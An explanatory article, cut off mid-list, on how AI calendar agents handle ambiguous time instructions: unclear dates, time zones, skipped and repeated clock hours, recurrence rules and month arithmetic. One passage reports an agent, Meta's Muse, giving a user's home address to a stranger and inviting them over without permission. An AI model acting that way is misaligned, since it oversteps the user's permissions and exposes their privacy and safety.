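# How AI agents that manage calendars should handle ambiguous time instructions

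## What does an agent have to decide when a time instruction is unclear?

A calendar agent is an AI program that books, moves and cancels events in a person's calendar when that person tells it to in ordinary language. At its core is a language model. The software around the model, its harness, supplies tools for reading and writing the calendar, some memory, and a way to reach the user. People give these agents the kind of instruction they would give a colleague, and colleagues fill in a great deal. Suppose a user in New York types the following on Tuesday, 8 December 2026:

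> Set up a call with London next Friday at 3.

"Next Friday" may mean 11 December, three days away, or 18 December, because English speakers differ on how they use the phrase. "At 3" may mean 3 o'clock in the user's time zone or in London's, which is five hours ahead in December. It could in principle also mean 3 a.m. The wording suggests a single call, but if the user has just complained that the two offices never talk, they could plausibly have meant a weekly one.

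The call could be on either of two Fridays, in New York or London time, and in the morning or afternoon, which gives eight possible start times. It could also be a single call or a series, which makes sixteen readings. Most are very unlikely; few people would ask for a call at 3 a.m. in New York, for example, even though it would be 8 a.m. in London. Common sense leaves about four: 10 a.m. or 3 p.m. New York time, on either Friday. It doesn't help much in choosing among these. A 3 p.m. call in New York would start at 8 on a Friday night in London, which suggests the user meant London time, but people mostly give times in their own time zone. The agent also has to work out who "London" is and how long the call should last, since the instruction specifies neither.

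### The agents now in use

Software that will act on such a sentence is now common. OpenAI launched personal agents called "dots" on 29 September 2026, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings first among their tasks. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscriptions include them, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In October, OpenAI added a plugin for Apple's iCloud Calendar to ChatGPT (Voorhees, *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting*, 2026).

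Google uses its Gemini models for similar work. In Google Chat, its workplace messenger, Gemini proposes times and attendees, and the user books the meeting with one click (GadgetBond, *Google Chat adds one-click meeting scheduling with Gemini*, 2026). In July, Google's AI Mode for search became able to add calendar events (Southern, *Google Brings Calendar To Personal Intelligence In AI Mode*, 2026). Fox News' *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (2026) also names Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark for tracking deadlines, and advises starting small.

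Other companies' agents can work in Google Calendar too. On 24 November 2026, Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* announced the general release of servers that give outside agents ready-made tools for Calendar and other Google services. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Google's setup guide covers Anthropic's Claude. An agent using the Calendar server can read events, look for a time that suits all attendees, create and edit events, and reply to invitations, according to Scalekit's *Announcing CIMD support for MCP Client registration*.

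How much an agent may do without approval depends largely on a setting. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before it even reads the calendar. Under "Allow read actions", it asks only before it changes something. "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes without asking. "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts, but OpenAI warns that this carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. An action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. OpenAI's examples include sending an invitation, so the London call may well need approval. They also include creating or editing a "record", so a private reminder might need approval too.

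TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that a dot uses read-only tools for background research it starts on its own, so it cannot send messages or change a connected app during that research; follow-up actions go through separate checks, and purchases need approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set preferences through Custom Rules. Google promises built-in user confirmations and administrator controls in its tools for outside agents. Even so, TechSpot describes a case in which Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger over.

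Approval prompts give only limited help with unclear instructions. ChatGPT's levels sort actions by type and risk, not by how confident the model is that it has understood the user. Suppose the agent has settled on Friday 11 December for the London call, but the user meant the 18th. Under a cautious setting, the user sees a card that describes the proposed event and can allow or decline it. They may notice the wrong date, but they may also miss it if they approve a dozen such cards a day. Under the most permissive setting, no card appears and the agent adds the event straight to the calendar. In both cases the agent picks a reading before the user sees anything, whereas asking a clarification question lets it learn which reading the user meant before it acts.

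### What a calendar event records

Civil time is the clock time and date in a place under its government's rules. Computers compare the civil times of two places by relating both to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the worldwide reference. A place's UTC offset is the difference, in hours and minutes, between its civil time and UTC. In December, London's offset is zero and New York's is minus five hours, so 3 p.m. in London is 10 a.m. in New York.

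In computing, a time zone is a region's full history of offsets and clock changes, identified by a name such as America/New_York or Europe/London. People often use "time zone" to mean the offset itself, as in "we're on minus five", but an offset is a single number that applies to a place on a given date. Software can use the time zone to work out the offset for any date.

An agent that books the London call has to turn the user's sentence into entries on a form. Glama's *create_event*, a directory page for a third-party Google Calendar tool, lists fields for a title, start, end, location, guests and description. The start is either an exact date and time with its UTC offset, such as 10:00 on 27 October 2023 at UTC−7, or a bare date for an all-day event. Glama also lists a security-hardened version of the tool, which requires the user's address, a title, a start and an end, and makes the time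 zone optional. That version has no guest field, so an agent limited to it could add the London call to the user's calendar but could not use the form to invite the people in London.

These forms have no field for uncertainty. An agent that is 60% sure about 11 December enters the same date as an agent that is certain, and nobody looking at the calendar afterwards can tell the difference. The agent also has to decide things the user never thought about. The request for a call gave no length, but the tool requires an end time. Calendar apps have long defaulted to half an hour or an hour, and hardly anyone minds.

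A repeating event also needs a recurrence rule, which is the stored instruction, such as "every Friday", that the calendar uses to work out each date. Scalekit, which sells software for connecting agents to calendars, points out that Google asks for a named time zone for recurring events, because events with only an offset shift by an hour after the clocks change. A weekly 3 p.m. call in London, entered in December with an offset of zero, would appear at 4 p.m. London time from late March.

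An event without guests is private, and the user can correct it at any time. Once the agent has sent invitations, other people plan around the date, and a correction means a second message and perhaps an apology.

### Ambiguous, vague, incomplete or impossible

"Unclear" covers several different conditions, and they call for different treatment.

An instruction is ambiguous when it has two or more definite readings. "Book the meeting room for 4/5" means 5 April to most Americans and 4 May to most Britons. The user has one of these dates in mind and the agent can list both, so one short question will establish which date the user means.

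The instruction "Put an hour of reading in the afternoon" is vague. It may or may not include 5 p.m., but more importantly, the user probably has no exact hour in mind. The agent should therefore choose a reasonable time instead of asking which hour the user meant, and 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. may work equally well.

"Book the dentist for Tuesday" gives no time for the agent to interpret. The user may know the time and have forgotten to mention it, or may be leaving the choice to the agent and the dentist, and the agent can't tell which from the text. A default can work well for the length of a call, but it would be a poor way to pick the hour of an appointment.

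Finally, an instruction can name a date that doesn't exist, or a time of day that a clock change skips. If a user says "Remind me about the rent on 31 April", the agent can only guess whether they meant 30 April, 1 May or 31 March, since April ends on the 30th. Software can hide the mistake. If a program passes the numbers for 31 April to JavaScript's built-in date constructor, it gets back 1 May with no error message.

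A sentence can have more than one of these problems. The London request is ambiguous about the day, the city and whether the time is a.m. or p.m., and it is incomplete because it doesn't give a length.

An agent can also mishandle a clear instruction, such as "Book the call for 3 p.m. London time on 11 December 2026." The correct entry in the New York user's calendar is 10 a.m., but an agent that adds the five-hour difference instead of subtracting it will enter 8 p.m. Asking for clarification would not prevent this arithmetic error, because the user has already supplied everything the agent needs. The remedy is to have ordinary code do the calculation, or at least check it.

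Sze and Zhang, in *Engineering an Agentic Scheduler*, show how a working system can separate the two kinds of fault. Their program plans martial arts training for several teams in a shared facility. The language model interprets loose preferences, such as keeping Friday relatively light, and proposes times for the sessions. Fixed rules in ordinary code then check whatever has an exact answer. These rules guard well against miscalculation but hardly at all against misunderstanding. In their running example, one team needs two two-hour sessions of Muay Thai sparring, at least two days apart, with no clash over people or space. If the model proposes Monday and Tuesday, the spacing rule catches the error. But if the coach wanted Friday evening free and the model took "relatively light" to mean one session instead of two, the timetable could pass every rule and still not be what the coach wanted.

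Misinterpreting an instruction and miscalculating a time can produce the same wrong calendar entry. If a call is scheduled five hours late, the agent may have misunderstood whose time zone the user meant by "3 o'clock", or it may have converted the time incorrectly. To tell which, someone needs a record of how the agent interpreted the instruction as well as the entry it made.

### What the agent can do about it

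For the London request, an agent has roughly these options:

| Option | What it looks like here |
|---|---|
| Look the answer up | The agent searches the user's mail and finds a note from London proposing Friday the 18th at 3, London time. |
| Guess silently | It books 18 December at 10 a.m. New York time, invites London and replies "Done". |
| Act and state the assumption | It makes the same booking and tells the user which Friday and whose 3 o'clock it assumed. |
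| Make a tentative entry | It places a provisional hold in the user's own calendar and invites nobody yet. |
| Ask | It asks whether the user means the 11th or the 18th before it changes anything. |
| Do nothing | It leaves the calendar as it was. |

Looking things up usually comes first, since it takes none of the user's time and needs only permission to read. Some searches settle the question, as the note from London does. Others only make one reading more likely. If the 11th is full of meetings, the user more likely meant the 18th, but they may have forgotten those meetings or may be happy to move one. An agent that treats a free slot as proof of what the user meant is still guessing.

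A silent guess will often be right, which is the most convenient outcome for everybody. A wrong guess can cause a silent error, a wrong action that is reported as successful, so nobody notices until it causes a problem. If the user meant the 11th and the agent booked the 18th, the calendar tool still correctly returns a confirmation and a link, because it created the event the agent requested. The people in London accept the invitation. The first sign of trouble comes on the 11th, when the user is ready for a call and nobody rings.

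Stating the assumption gives the user a chance to catch a mistake, provided the statement covers the doubtful point. "Friday 18 December, 10 a.m. your time, 3 p.m. in London" shows which Friday and which time zone the agent chose, whereas "Booked for next Friday at 3" only repeats the user's words. But the user still has to read the message, and by then the invitation has gone out. A tentative entry lets the agent hold the time without sending the invitation, but nobody in London has agreed to the time yet, and a hold that nobody confirms clutters the calendar.

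Asking prevents the error if the user answers, but an agent can over-ask by checking when the instruction was clear or when the answer would not change the action. For example, it would be over-asking if the agent checked whether the London call is at 3 in the morning. It would also be over-asking if a user wanted a call with Toronto and the agent asked whether "3" means New York or Toronto time, because the two cities are in the same time zone.

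If an instruction gives an impossible date and the agent can't reach the user, it makes sense for the agent to do nothing, as long as it reports that. Otherwise the user will think the reminder was set.

An agent can also combine these. It might hold 10 a.m. on both Fridays, ask which one the user meant, and delete the other hold once the user answers. Whether this is worth doing depends on how likely each reading is and how serious a mistake would be.

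## When does a clock time fail to name exactly one moment?

A date, a clock time and a time zone nearly always identify a single moment. The exceptions come twice a year, in places that change their clocks. Much more often, the agent doesn't know the right zone because the user left it out or gave the wrong one. Even the right zone may not be enough for an event months away, since governments can change the zone's rules in the meantime.

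### Skipped and repeated hours

Software converts a clock time to UTC by subtracting the place's offset. New York's offset is minus five hours in winter, so 10 a.m. there on 11 December is 15:00 UTC. In summer the offset is minus four hours, and which offset applies depends on the moment the software is calculating. A reliable method is to subtract each offset to get a candidate moment, look up the offset New York uses at that moment, and keep the candidate only if the two offsets match.

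| New York clock time in 2026 | Offset tried | Candidate moment | New York's offset at that moment | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m., 11 December | −5 | 15:00 UTC | −5 | Yes |
| | −4 | 14:00 UTC | −5 | No |
| 2:30 a.m., 8 March | −5 | 07:30 UTC | −4 | No |
| | −4 | 06:30 UTC | −5 | No |
| 1:30 a.m., 1 November | −4 | 05:30 UTC | −4 | Yes |
| | −5 | 06:30 UTC | −5 | Yes |

A clock time names no moment when the clocks skip it, and two moments when they repeat it. New York's clocks went forward on 8 March at 07:00 UTC, from 2 a.m. to 3 a.m., so they never showed 2:30 a.m. that day. On 1 November they went back at 06:00 UTC, from 2 a.m. to 1 a.m., so they showed 1:30 a.m. at 05:30 UTC and again an hour later. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), the right answer to a test question for language models can be a pair of moments or a statement that none exists.

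Such times are rare. *PEP 495* (Belopolsky and Peters, 2015), the proposal that gave Python a way to tell repeated clock times apart, puts them at two hours a year, or 0.02% of the time. In New York they also fall early on a Sunday, when few people hold meetings. An agent is more likely to encounter them in alarms, night shifts and travel, or in calls to countries where Sunday is a working day. For example, when 1:30 a.m. occurred twice in New York on 1 November, it was 8:30 a.m. in Riyadh the first time and 9:30 a.m. the second.

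### What software does with these times

Calendar programs commonly exchange events in a format called iCalendar, and Desruisseaux (2009), in *iCalendar*, sets out the rules for it. A repeated time means its first occurrence, so 1:30 a.m. on 1 November is 05:30 UTC. For a skipped time, the program uses the offset from before the change. That turns 2:30 a.m. on 8 March into 07:30 UTC, when New York clocks showed 3:30. (A 2015 correction in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) extends this rule to skipped times in repeating events.)

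Python gives the same results by default. Every time of day in Python has a "fold" attribute, which is 0 unless set to 1. In the repeated hour, 0 means the first occurrence and 1 the second. In the skipped hour, 0 means the offset from before the change and 1 the offset from after it.

JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, has a newer set of date tools called Temporal. The documentation from TC39, the committee that maintains the language's standard, describes a "disambiguation" option for clock times that don't name exactly one moment. Effect, a library that follows Temporal, lists the option's four possible values.

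| Software and setting | 2:30 a.m., 8 March | 1:30 a.m., 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| iCalendar | 3:30 a.m. | First 1:30 |
| Python, fold 0 (default) | 3:30 a.m. | First 1:30 |
| Python, fold 1 | 1:30 a.m. | Second 1:30 |
| Temporal, "compatible" (default) | 3:30 a.m. | First 1:30 |
| Temporal, "earlier" | 1:30 a.m. | First 1:30 |
| Temporal, "later" | 3:30 a.m. | Second 1:30 |
| Temporal, "reject" | Error | Error |

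Under "reject", the program gets an error instead of a time, so it has to deal with the problem. Python itself has no such option, as *Ambiguity passes silently* points out in the documentation for Whenever, a Python library that does offer one. Belopolsky and Peters considered raising an error but decided against it, because Python looks up offsets internally during routine jobs such as searching a list, where an error would do more harm than good. They supply a few lines of code for programmers who want the check. They note that an interactive program can ask the user, while a program running on a server might log a warning and choose a default. A calendar agent can do either, depending on whether the user is there to answer.

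Programs don't always follow the shared default. libical's *Known RFC Exceptions* says that this open-source calendar library does not apply the first-occurrence rule when it reads an event, and so gets some durations wrong. Python ignores fold when it subtracts one time from another in the same zone, so it calculates a duration of zero for an hour-long event that runs from the first 1:30 to the second.

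Even when the software follows the rules perfectly, a default makes the result definite without showing what the user meant. Suppose a user in New York had a bus to catch at 3 a.m. on 8 March and asked for an alarm at 2:30 to get half an hour's warning. The clocks went directly from 1:59 to 3:00 that night, so the alarm needed to go off at 1:30. The usual default would have set it for 3:30, half an hour after the bus left. But 3:30 would have been right for a user who put bread dough in the fridge at 10:30 p.m. and asked for a 2:30 alarm to check it four hours later.

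In both cases the agent could have found out what the user meant from the bus ticket or the recipe. If it had only the instruction "Wake me at 2:30", only the user could have said which time they meant, and the agent should at least have told them that there would be no 2:30 that night.

Context can often settle which occurrence of a repeated time is meant, too. If the invitation from Riyadh gives 9:30 Riyadh time, the call is at the second 1:30 in New York. For a lift from the airport, the plane's landing time can settle it. But sometimes the user hasn't chosen between the two. Belopolsky and Peters imagine a conversation in which Bob suggests a stargazing party at 1:30 a.m. and Alice points out that 1:30 will happen twice. Bob hadn't thought about it, and picks the first. Searching his email beforehand would not have settled the time, because he hadn't yet made a choice.

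The wording of the question also matters. In another version of the conversation, Alice suggests the party and Bob asks whether daylight saving time will be in effect, but she has no idea what he means. An agent would do better to ask, "Before or after the clocks go back?"

### Whose clock the user means

A clock time without a time zone can refer to more than one moment, and the right zone depends on the kind of event. If a New Yorker says "Book dinner in Chicago on Friday at 7", they mean 7 in Chicago, because restaurants use local time, as do dentists, theatres and train timetables. The agent needs to know where the event is, which it can usually look up, but it doesn't need to ask about the zone.

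A call has no venue, so the agent has to decide whether the time is in the user's time zone or the guest's. As with the London call, an earlier message might make this clear, or the user might have a known habit, such as always giving times in the guest's zone. Otherwise, only the user can say which zone they meant.

A clock time can also be ambiguous when the user is traveling. Suppose the New Yorker is visiting Los Angeles and says, "Set up a call with my team on Thursday at 11." The team is in New York. The user could mean 11 a.m. New York time, which is 8 a.m. in Los Angeles, or 11 a.m. Los Angeles time, which is 2 p.m. in New York. Both are reasonable working hours. The agent should first check whether the user will be home by Thursday, in which case both readings give the same time. If the user will still be away, the agent probably has to ask.

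W3C's *Working with Time and Timezones* (2025), draft guidance from the web's main standards body, suggests several ways to find a user's time zone. Software can let the user choose a zone and remember it, or use location data. Knowing the country is often enough, since by W3C's count only twenty countries have more than one zone. These methods work well for finding out where the user is, but they don't show whether a user in Los Angeles meant New York time.

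Some times shouldn't have a time zone. A traveller who says "Remind me to take my tablet at 8 tomorrow" may well mean 8 o'clock wherever they wake up. For some medicines, though, the interval between doses matters more, and the agent needs to know about the previous dose. iCalendar supports times without a zone through what Desruisseaux calls "floating" time, a clock time tied to no zone. Floating time suits a personal reminder, but two meeting guests in different zones who receive a floating 3 p.m. may each join at 3 p.m. on their own clock, hours apart.

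Programs can also interpret a missing zone differently. In iCalendar, a time with no zone is floating. For data exchanged between programs, W3C generally advises treating it as UTC, but lets software use the user's local zone where there is good reason. If a New York user asks for 3 p.m. in December and the agent passes on "15:00" with no zone, a program that assumes UTC will put the event at 10 a.m. New York time. The agent should attach a zone whenever it sends a fixed time to another program, even if the user's request was clear without one.

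### Wrong abbreviations and bare offsets

People also name time zones incorrectly. "EST" stands for Eastern Standard Time, five hours behind UTC, but in July New York is on Eastern Daylight Time, four hours behind. Taken literally, "3 p.m. EST" in July is 4 p.m. in New York. Hardly any New Yorkers mean that, because they write "EST" all year for local time. But Jamaica and Panama stay on EST through the summer, so a colleague in Kingston who writes "3 p.m. EST" in July is using the term correctly. The agent can usually tell which time is meant from where the writer is, but it may need to ask if a New Yorker is arranging a call with someone in Kingston.

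"CST" can mean Central Standard Time in North America (UTC−6), China Standard Time (UTC+8) or Cuba Standard Time (UTC−5). An agent can normally rule out China Standard Time if everyone involved is in Texas.

The abbreviation CST became harder to interpret in 2026, when Alberta decided to stop changing its clocks and stay six hours behind UTC. The time zone database, the public record of offsets and clock changes that most software relies on, now labels Alberta's time CST, according to release notes reproduced by NetBSD (2026), an operating system project. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) hosts the database and its mailing list, where a contributor reported that the province's own term is "Alberta Time" (IANA, *Alberta's change is actually official now*, 2026). When the database program PostgreSQL adopted the change, Lane (2026) wrote in *Update time zone data files to tzdata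 release 2026c* that it assumed CST "for lack of any clarity on the point".

Next July, "3 p.m. CST" will mean 21:00 UTC if someone in Calgary writes it to mean local time. If it comes from someone in Chicago who uses "CST" all year, it will probably mean 20:00 UTC, because Chicago will be on daylight time.

British Columbia has made a similar change and now stays seven hours behind UTC all year. IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026) uses the abbreviation MST for it, though this may change if people there come to prefer another. Many people in Vancouver will presumably keep writing "PST" or "Pacific time" out of habit. In December those labels would be an hour off, because Seattle and Los Angeles are on Pacific Standard Time and Vancouver no longer is. If a user then asks for "3 p.m. Pacific with the Vancouver office", the agent can't be sure whether they mean Vancouver's time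 or Seattle's. In June the agent wouldn't need to ask, because the two cities have the same time.

A numerical offset avoids the trouble with names. "3 p.m. on 11 December, UTC−7" is one definite moment, which may be all the agent needs for a single call. But the offset doesn't identify the place. In December, Phoenix, Denver and Vancouver are all seven hours behind UTC, but by July Denver will be only six behind. W3C cites Arizona as a place where software can't always identify the time zone from the country, the current time and the offset. To repeat the event or move it to another season, the agent needs the zone, which it can normally get from the sender's city.

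Agents can also attach the wrong offset themselves. Suppose an agent in July books a New York meeting for 3 p.m. in December and copies the current offset, UTC−4. That puts the meeting at 19:00 UTC, which will be 2 p.m. in New York. Asking the user wouldn't help, but software can catch the mistake if the agent also supplies the time zone. JavaScript's Temporal API normally raises an error when the offset doesn't match the zone on that date.

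### When a government changes the rules after the booking

A calendar calculates the moment of a future event from today's time zone rules. If a government then changes the local UTC offset, the event's clock time no longer matches that moment, and the calendar can keep only one of them.

Morocco provided a case in 2026. It had been an hour ahead of UTC for about eight years, and it moved to UTC itself on 20 September. Suppose that in June an agent booked a call for 3 p.m. in Casablanca on Thursday 1 October, with a guest in London. At the time, both cities were due to be an hour ahead of UTC that day, so the call was at 14:00 UTC and 3 p.m. for everyone. After the change, the result depends on what the calendar stored:

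| What the calendar stored in June | Time in Casablanca | Time in London |
|---|---|---|
| The moment, 14:00 UTC | 2 p.m. | 3 p.m. |
| 3 p.m. with the zone Africa/Casablanca | 3 p.m. | 4 p.m. |

If the event is a visit to an office in Casablanca, the second row is right, because the office opens and closes by local clocks. The first row is right for a broadcast that starts at 14:00 UTC. The agent can work this out from the type of event in both cases, but it often can't for a call between two people. The London guest may have another meeting at 4, and the user in Casablanca may have one at 2. The agent should tell the user that the two times no longer match because of the change, and ask which to keep.

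For future events, W3C recommends storing the time zone and not just an offset. It prefers a UTC time with the zone's name, but that by itself would not have kept the Casablanca event at 3 p.m., because a calendar with the new rules would have shown 14:00 UTC as 2 p.m. there. W3C acknowledges that software has to check stored UTC times after a rule change if the clock time is meant to stay the same.

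A safer record holds the clock time, the zone and the offset expected when the booking was made. For the Casablanca call, these are 3 p.m., Africa/Casablanca and plus one hour. When the new rules arrive, the stored offset no longer matches the zone, and Temporal raises an error by default. TC39 gives the example of Brazil, which abolished daylight saving time in 2019, leaving stored times for 2020 and later in doubt. A program can also tell Temporal to ignore the old offset, which keeps the clock time but may change the moment it refers to, according to Deno, a system for running JavaScript. The error is more useful for an agent because it shows which bookings need attention.

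None of this works until the software has the new rules. The database has no fixed release schedule, and governments don't always give much warning. The release covering Morocco and Alberta came out on 8 July, about ten weeks before Morocco's change. Python's *Releases* (2026) dates the release covering Chile's Aysén Region to 22 March 2025, only two weeks before a change due on 5 April. Each computer then has to install the update. OMG! Ubuntu (2026), a news site about the Ubuntu operating system, warned that machines without it would keep applying the old rules. Until all the guests' computers have the update, two guests can see different times for the same event.

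Outdated time zone data can also make an agent treat a clock time as repeated when it isn't. Before British Columbia's change, Vancouver's clocks were due to go back on 1 November 2026, which would have made 1:30 a.m. happen twice. Because of the change, it happened only once, but an agent using the old rules might have asked a user in Vancouver which 1:30 they meant. A language model's memory of the rules can also be out of date, so an agent should take offsets from an up-to-date database.

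A clock time can become ambiguous when a time zone splits. Chile's Aysén region shared the zone America/Santiago with the national capital until it stopped changing its clocks and got its own zone, America/Coyhaique. If a calendar had stored a 3 p.m. appointment in Coyhaique, the regional capital, under America/Santiago, the appointment would then have appeared at 4 p.m. local time during the winter. An agent couldn't have detected the mistake from the zone's name alone, because many events under America/Santiago really were in Santiago. If the agent had also kept the address, it could have moved the appointment to the new zone without asking anyone.

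## What is ambiguous about an event that repeats, or a date counted in months?

An agent that books a repeating event chooses many dates at once, most of them months away. A user who says "every other Friday" or "monthly on the 31st" has rarely thought about all of those dates, and neither phrase fully specifies the series.

### How a rule produces dates

In iCalendar, the start and recurrence rule for a call every other Friday at 3 p.m. New York time look like this:

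```
DTSTART;TZID=America/New_York:20261211T150000
RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY;INTERVAL=2;BYDAY=FR;COUNT=4
```

The first line sets the start at 3 p.m. on 11 December 2026, in New York's time zone. The second line is the rule for repeating the event. FREQ=WEEKLY makes it weekly, INTERVAL=2 keeps every second week, BYDAY=FR picks the Friday in each, and COUNT=4 ends the series after four calls. A program that expands the rule gets 11 and 25 December, then 8 and 22 January. The rule has no clock time, so the program copies 3 p.m. from the first line to each date and looks up New York's UTC offset for that day.

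A series can also end on a date. Desruisseaux makes that date inclusive, but an agent could still end the series a day early. In one of the standard's examples, a 9 a.m. event in New York described as "Daily until December 24, 1997" last occurs on the 23rd, because the rule ends at midnight UTC at the start of the 24th. If a user says "until the 24th" and wants the 24th included, the agent has to set a later end. A rule with no end repeats forever in principle, but Google's *Create a recurring event* gives a limit of 730 occurrences, which is two years of a daily reminder.

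The start date also has to fit the rule, because the standard leaves the result undefined when it doesn't. One program might show an extra event on the start date and another might not. Lui argues in *LLM vs Truth Engine*, a blog post from a maker of calendar tools for agents, that a rule and a start date produce exactly one correct list of dates. But three of Lui's five test rules start on 1 January and describe other days, such as the second Friday of the month, so their results are undefined. If a user says on Tuesday 8 December, "Block out every Friday afternoon, starting now", the agent should enter Friday the 11th as the start.

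### Ten in New York or three in London

Suppose a user in New York had asked, at the start of 2026, for a weekly Tuesday call with London at "10 a.m. for us, 3 p.m. for them". The instruction is ambiguous even though it gives both times. The two cities are usually five hours apart, but in 2026 the gap was four hours from 8 to 29 March, when only New York had moved its clocks forward, and from 25 October to 1 November, when only London had moved them back. A recurrence rule takes its clock time from one zone, so in those weeks the call could stay at 10 a.m. in New York or at 3 p.m. in London, but not both.

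| Tuesdays in 2026 | Series fixed to New York time | Series fixed to London time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January to 3 March | 10 a.m. New York, 3 p.m. London | The same |
| 10, 17 and 24 March | 10 a.m. New York, 2 p.m. London | 11 a.m. New York, 3 p.m. London |
| 31 March to 20 October | 10 a.m. New York, 3 p.m. London | The same |
| 27 October | 10 a.m. New York, 2 p.m. London | 11 a.m. New York, 3 p.m. London |
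| 3 November to 29 December | 10 a.m. New York, 3 p.m. London | The same |

The wrong choice would have looked right in 48 weeks out of 52. Anyone who checked the first few calls in January would have found nothing wrong, and by March nobody would have remembered that there had been a choice. This makes the error hard to trace.

Calendar programs generally use the organizer's time zone, and that may be what the user wants. But if the London team has another meeting every Tuesday from 2 to 3, a series fixed to New York time will clash with it in the weeks when New York is four hours behind London instead of five. An agent that can see both calendars can check those weeks for clashes before it decides. If the user sets up the call this December, the New York and London versions don't differ until 16 March 2027, so the agent could also book the call right away and ask in February: "For two weeks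 in March, should the call stay at 10 for you or at 3 for London?"

### "Biweekly", "monthly" and "every other Friday"

"Biweekly" means every two weeks to some people and twice a week to others. The rest of the sentence often helps, since a "biweekly meeting on Fridays" can hardly happen twice a week. But "biweekly on Tuesdays and Thursdays" could mean both days every week, or both days every second week, which is how Lui uses the word. If the meetings start on 3 March 2026, the eighth would be on 26 March under the first reading and on 16 April under the second.

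"Every other Friday" gives an interval but no starting point. If a user asks on 8 December for a call every other Friday, the series could begin on the 11th or the 18th. The calendar counts the interval from the start date, so the agent has to choose one. If the call is meant to follow a planning meeting that already takes place every second Friday, the agent may be able to use the same Fridays. Otherwise it should probably ask, because a wrong guess would put every call in the wrong week.

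When a rule repeats an event on two days of the week, the dates can depend on which day the week begins. Desruisseaux gives the example of an event every other week on Tuesday and Sunday, starting on Tuesday 5 August 1997, with four occurrences. If weeks begin on Monday, the event falls on 5, 10, 19 and 24 August. If weeks begin on Sunday, Sunday the 10th belongs to the week the rule skips, and the dates become 5, 17, 19 and 31 August. The standard assumes Monday unless the rule specifies another day. Many American calendars show weeks that start on Sunday, so the default could surprise an American user.

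"Monthly" has two common readings. Suppose the user has a call on Friday 11 December and says, "Make it monthly." The next one could be on the second Friday, 8 January, or on the 11th, which is a Monday. The user almost certainly wants a Friday for a meeting, but the 11th for a credit card bill. The ambiguity in "every fourth Friday" is harder to notice. It can mean every four weeks or the fourth Friday of each month. If the series starts on 25 December, both readings put the next event on 22 January. They first differ in February, when the four-week reading gives the 19th and the monthly reading gives the 26th.

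### The 31st of every month

Only seven months have a 31st. When a user asks for a reminder "monthly on the 31st", a calendar can leave out the other five months, move the reminder back to the last day of the month, or move it forward into the next month. Existing software does all three:

| Treatment | February 2027 | April 2027 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | No event | No event | Google Calendar, Apple Calendar |
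| Move back | 28 February | 30 April | Microsoft Exchange |
| Move forward | 3 March | 1 May | DHTMLX's scheduler |

The first row comes from Phabricator's *Schedule monthly events on the 29th, 30th or 31st*, where a developer calls the behavior "real confusing and bad". The second is in Microsoft's *AbsoluteMonthlyRecurrence*. For the third, a reply in the forum thread *repeat 31 day every 1 month* explains that DHTMLX's component follows JavaScript's date arithmetic and that this is not a bug.

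Users complain about more than one way of handling an event that repeats on the 31st. In *How do I create a recurring event*, a Mac user who has to hand in timesheets at the end of each month finds that repeating on the 31st misses the shorter months. In *Recurring meeting api with param monthly_day as 31*, a developer using Zoom asks how to remove the meetings it has created on the 30th. A commenter on a Mozilla bug report writes that German banks carry out a standing transfer for the 31st on the last banking day of the month. In January 2027 that would presumably be Friday the 29th, as the 31st is a Sunday.

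The iCalendar standard (Desruisseaux) requires programs to ignore dates that don't exist, such as 30 February, and to leave them out of the count. A series with a fixed number of events can therefore end later than the user expects. If a user wants six monthly payments on the 31st, starting in January, the last one falls in October instead of June.

The standard originally had two conflicting rules for repeating events at clock times that don't exist. Under the first, programs were to ignore those times, as they do dates that don't exist, so a nightly 2:30 a.m. event in New York would have had no occurrence on 8 March 2026. Under the second, programs were to treat the occurrence like a single event in a skipped hour and move it to 3:30. The 2015 correction listed by RFC Editor kept the second rule, and according to its notes, Apple's and Google's calendars already worked that way.

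Not all programmers have followed the correction. The bug report *JMAP CalendarEvent/query returns no expanded occurrences for a daily Pacific/Auckland recurrence* describes a search in Stalwart, a calendar server, that left out every occurrence of a daily event in Auckland because one fell in a skipped hour. The proposed fix restores the other occurrences but still leaves out that day.

*RFC 7529* (Daboo and Yakushev, 2015) added a SKIP option that sets what happens when a repeating event falls on a date that doesn't exist. OMIT, the default, leaves the date out, BACKWARD moves it to the previous valid day, and FORWARD moves it to the next one. For example, a yearly event that starts on 29 February 2012 normally appears only in leap years, but with SKIP=FORWARD it appears on 1 March in the other years.

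The option works only in rules that also name a calendar system, because Daboo and Yakushev designed the extension mainly for events that follow the Chinese, Hebrew and other calendars. Software that doesn't support the extension may reject the event or treat it as happening only once, so an agent that sends such an invitation can't be sure that the guests will see the whole series.

Daboo and Yakushev also suggest a simpler way. Someone who creates a monthly event starting on 31 January probably means the last day of every month, which an ordinary rule can express with BYMONTHDAY=-1. This seems right for rent and timesheets. But if the event starts on 30 April, which is both the 30th and the last day of the month, the agent can't tell from the start date whether the next one should be on 30 May or 31 May.

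When a user sets an event to repeat on the 31st of each month, Outlook warns that in shorter months it will fall on the last day, according to Telerik's *ScheduleView* (2013). An agent can do the same in its reply: "I've set it for the 31st, or the last day in shorter months." It should then check that the rule it wrote does this in the user's calendar program.

### Counting in months

A single date can cause the same problem. If a user says on 30 November 2026, "Remind me in three months", the starting date and the number of months are clear, but February 2027 has no 30th.

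Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, give an exact account of such cases. They represent a date as a year, a month and a day. Adding months changes the month, and the year if necessary, but leaves the day alone. The result here is 30 February 2027. A separate step called rounding then deals with the invalid date in one of three modes:

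- Rounding down gives the last day of that month, 28 February.
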